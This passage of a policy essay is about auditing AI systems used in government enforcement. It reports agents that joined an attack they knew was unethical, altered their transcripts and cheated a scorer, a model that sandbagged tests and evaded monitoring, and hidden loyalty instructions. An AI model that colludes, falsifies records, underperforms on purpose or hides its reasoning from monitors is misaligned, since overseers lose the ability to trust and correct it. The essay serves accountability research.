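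| The 50 staff who run the system | 99.8% | 88% |
| Five of those staff | 99.98% | 99% |

Both estimates are unreliable, but the comparison does not depend on them. Each of the 50 staff would have to be 200 times as likely to leak as each of the 10,000 inspectors for the secret to be equally likely to come out.

AI systems might refuse improper orders or report them, but 10,000 copies of one model could be a much weaker check than 10,000 people. If each of 10,000 inspectors independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting in public, somebody almost certainly will. If a model has the same chance of objecting and all its copies behave alike, the chance that any of them objects is still only 1 in 1,000. Real copies vary somewhat. Still, Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack on Hugging Face grew, over 90% quickly joined in, although they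 acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task.

### The published rule and the operative rule

A reader who understands the published rule may still not know which rule the system applies, because a trained model's rule is encoded in millions or billions of numbers. Caputo points out that an agency can change the operative rule by updating the model, without changing the published text. For example, an updated benefits system might give less weight to an applicant's work history and more to medical evidence. Suppose it approves 60,000 of 100,000 applications both before and after the update. If 5,000 people who would have qualified now fail and 5,000 others take their places, the approval rate stays at 60% and the annual report shows no change.

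Caputo would require the agency to announce and explain any update that substantially alters results, reasons or the people affected. An auditor can find such changes by running the old and new versions on the same 100,000 files and comparing the answers. Nobody can test a human inspector this way, because the inspector remembers the file and may be in a different mood the second time. To check whether donations affect the results, an auditor who suspects the minister could run each donor's tax return through the system twice, the second time without the donation.

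These replays work only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. AI models can do something similar, at least when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, reported that the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

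Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which is the closest thing they produce to an official's case notes. In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because the model had more control over it and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI added that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

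According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the technique behind it, a more efficient design called a looped Transformer. They feared that other companies would take it further, until people could not follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on a common standard. Unless governments require such a standard, an agency that upgrades to a better model may get less informative notes from it.

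An agency could also have a language model write letters explaining its decisions. Caputo expects these to be much more useful than today's form letters, but warns that a model can give plausible reasons that did not drive the decision. Auditors can test for this. If a letter gives a claimant's savings as the reason for a refusal, an auditor can lower the savings in a copy of her file and run it through the system again. If the system still refuses her, the letter is wrong or incomplete.

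### The duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar calls systems "automatic authorities" when they largely determine what we may know, what we may have and what options we get. He argues that power over people must be legitimate, and his publicity requirement adds that competent members of the community must be able to determine that it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises him as holding that those who design and use such systems therefore owe the public reasons good enough for a reasonable person to tell whether she is governed legitimately.

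The duty Lazar describes does not depend on deterrence, so a government would still owe the explanation even if giving it restrained nobody. The duty also requires more than explaining a decision to the person it affects. A taxpayer may receive a good explanation of her own audit and still not know that the system audits opposition donors three times as often as other people.

Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be infeasible. He suggests that governments and companies could instead publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters about serious decisions and let people have decisions reviewed. This is a sensible minimum, but published principles inform the public only if somebody checks that the model follows them. Abiri also asks whether people accept a system's authority as rightful, which is different from whether it is rightful. Most Salvadorans supported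 their government's mass detentions, so an AI system that chose whom to detain might have met his standard easily.

### Software that reads for the public

Caputo's main argument is that AI could make government easier to check. He thinks American government has been in a trap since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate railways. Difficult problems need expert agencies, but outsiders cannot judge the experts' decisions, so courts check whether an agency followed the proper procedure. The procedures then become hard to follow too. When the Environmental Protection Agency revised one number in its limits on fine-particle pollution, it took three years, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

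He calls how easily outsiders can understand government its "scrutability". AI could improve it by answering a citizen's questions from the full record, or by showing a legislator how a conclusion changes if she changes an assumption. It could also check every decision, while a human auditor can only check a sample. A correction to a single AI system also applies to every later case, whereas a judge who corrects one biased inspector out of 10,000 leaves the rest unchanged.

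A hypothetical example shows how much checking every decision could help. Suppose the tax system makes a million decisions a year, of which 100 are abusive. An AI reads them all and catches 80 of the abuses, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the proper decisions, about 10,000. At ten minutes each, one person could check every flagged decision in less than a working year. If she spent the same time on 10,000 decisions chosen at random, she would expect to find one abuse.

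This works only if the reader and the system make different mistakes. If the agency uses the same model for both, and the model misunderstands the tax code, the reader will approve the errors.

Caputo's proposal assumes that the cost of checking government will grow more slowly than the complexity of what government does. He gives three reasons. Checking work generally costs less than doing it, an audit method can be reused in many cases once someone has designed it, and people can compare auditors' conclusions with what later happens. If the cost of audits instead rises in step with the complexity of the models, he says, his reforms will just add another layer of paperwork.

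The review of the Hugging Face attack is a hard test of that premise. Wijk and colleagues faced about 63,000 messages, 6,000 files, and transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. In six days at OpenAI, they spent roughly $400,000 of computing credits, mostly on AI agents that read the records for them. They say a similar review would have been infeasible in that time without AI.

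But the investigators call those agents "often-unreliable". The agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, wrote over a thousand pages that often failed to highlight what mattered, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript they were reading. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. AI greatly reduced the work of reading, as Caputo predicts, but the people using it could not check most of what it told them. His premise is more likely to hold for tax audits, which are far simpler than an investigation of an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of AI misconduct, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

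### Who supplies the reader

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI, whose agents they were investigating, also supplied the records and computing credits, set the period they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that OpenAI was generous with access and made no important removals beyond those they marked. A less cooperative company could have used the same arrangement to hide a lot.

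Caputo sees a similar danger when an agency supplies the chatbot that explains its proposals to the public. The agency could mislead people without lying, by stressing benefits, playing down costs and describing the alternatives badly. He would require the agency to present the alternatives fairly, have an independent body check samples of the answers, and let people sue over bias. He also worries about private vendors, because an agency that depends on one company's system may be unable to insist on audits or switch to another.

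Citizens would be safer getting the software that reads an agency's records from someone other than that agency. Courts could also test rival products by planting invented abuses in a copy of the records and counting how many each product finds.

Rich parties will buy better software for reading the records. Caputo answers that lobbyists already understand the records, so ordinary people have more to gain. But faster reading does not solve the problem that Downs described. In the customs example, even if software cut the reading to one minute, the voter would spend 33 cents' worth of time for an expected gain of a twentieth of a cent. Most people will not ask, so software that raises an alarm unprompted, perhaps run by a charity or a newspaper, would help more than a chatbot that waits for questions.

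### Condemning a machine

An AI enforcer may make abuse harder to condemn. Caputo warns of "value laundering", in which officials present a political choice as the neutral result of a calculation. For instance, someone has to decide how many innocent people a fraud detector may accuse for each cheat it catches. A minister who announced that number would have to defend it, but if an engineer sets it inside the model, the minister can tell angry taxpayers that the computer selected them.

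*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes two further difficulties. Many laws depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear how to apply intent to a machine. Some conduct that is harmless when people do it becomes harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer can note the cars on one street for an afternoon without troubling anyone, but a system that notes every car in the country for a year gives the police a record of everyone's movements, even though no single entry is worse than the officer's.

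On the other hand, replaying an AI system's decision can provide evidence that is easier to judge than a complaint. A taxpayer who thinks an inspector disliked her politics can rarely prove it. If the system audits her return when it lists a political donation but not when the donation is removed, the audit is hard to defend unless one approves of auditing people for their politics.

### Reaching whoever gives the orders

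An AI system cannot lose its job or reputation through public condemnation, so any penalty has to reach the people who command it. Human inspectors who fear punishment also restrain their superiors, and replacing them with AI systems removes that restraint.

Suppose the minister wants 10,000 unlawful audits, which are worth 1 million to him. In the first section, an officer who broke the rules faced an expected penalty of 840. If each audit exposes an inspector to the same risk, the minister must offer promotions and favours worth at least 840 per audit, or 8.4 million in all, so he gives up the idea. If an AI system does the audits, he doesn't have to offer anything, and the only expected penalty left is his own. He will give the order unless that penalty exceeds 1 million.

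If a minister's wrongdoing has the same 8.4% chance of being penalized as the officer's, the penalty must be about 12 million to deter him. If complete public logs ensure that the audits come to light, the chance rises to 14% and a penalty of about 7 million is enough. Logs therefore help deter a minister only if someone is able to punish him.

Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system, recording who owns it, who can authorise changes and what has changed. Under Robodebt, nobody had made the individual calculations, and the minister escaped a finding of corruption because officials had misled him. A named owner and a dated list of changes would make both excuses harder to use. But Caputo would rely partly on inspectors general to audit these systems, and the dismissals of January 2025 showed how easily an American president can remove those inspectors.

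### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another approach is to design AI systems that refuse illegal orders, as a scrupulous inspector would. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to reject illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. That law assumes that a human agent has his own duty to obey the law and can be held responsible for breaking it, which stops his employer from profiting by harm done through him. An AI agent doesn't fear punishment, so its developers would have to build in the refusal. The uniformity of copies would then be an advantage, since every copy would refuse the minister's illegal order.

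The proposal works best when the order is plainly illegal. The secret American rule on entering homes is a harder case because the department's lawyers had approved it. A law-following system that deferred to the lawyers would have broken down the doors, while one that followed its own reading of the law would have overruled officials whom voters can at least remove indirectly. A reasonable compromise might be a system that applies only rules and interpretations the government has published, so a secret memo would have no effect on it.

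Publication would not help against an unjust law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". South Africa published its pass laws in full, and a law-following AI system would have enforced them on everyone, every day, whereas a human policeman could choose not to.

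### When an AI system expects inspection

Officials are supposed to behave better when they expect people to look. OpenAI had given the agents in the Hugging Face attack a test of hacking skill in which many of the tasks were impossible. The agents wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but they kept cheating. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues reviewed showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, which led to the false entries.

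People falsify records too, as the Manila police seem to have done when they planted guns. The agents were also taking a test, and their written reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the scorer, not human readers. But we can't safely assume that an AI enforcer will behave better just because it has evidence that somebody is checking. In the tax authority, it matters more whether the minister expects his own instructions to become public.

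### Hidden instructions and Kant's test

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Abiri objects that private companies write these "constitutions" without authority from the people they affect. Kant's publicity test cannot settle this objection, because a maxim that can be made public may still be unjust. The test is more useful for unpublished instructions.

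Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with access to advanced AI might give it a secret loyalty to themselves. The system would follow its published rules in ordinary cases and serve those people when it mattered. The maxim "obey the law unless the party needs something else" fails Kant's publicity test. If a minister announced it, the opposition would never let the state install the system, and it would be right to object, which meets the condition Luban added to the test.

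Some hidden instructions are defensible. The tax authority may have good reason to conceal the size of the discrepancy that triggers an audit. It could announce that the system has confidential instructions, that they cover only such thresholds, and that a judge has read them and found no mention of politics. This second-order publicity would turn a deep secret into a shallow one.

In a small case of the harmful kind, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found in February 2025 that its instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and withdrew it. The instruction could not survive disclosure, as Kant would have predicted, but that check depended on users finding it.

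The users could find the instruction because it was a line of text. Critics of a human official usually know only the maxim he announces, whereas a court could read an AI system's instructions and test the maxim actually in force. A loyalty trained into a model does not appear as text, and replays will miss it unless the auditor happens to include a case that triggers it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that auditors examine the training data and training code as well as the model. The auditors' approval would give little assurance if the minister could dismiss them.
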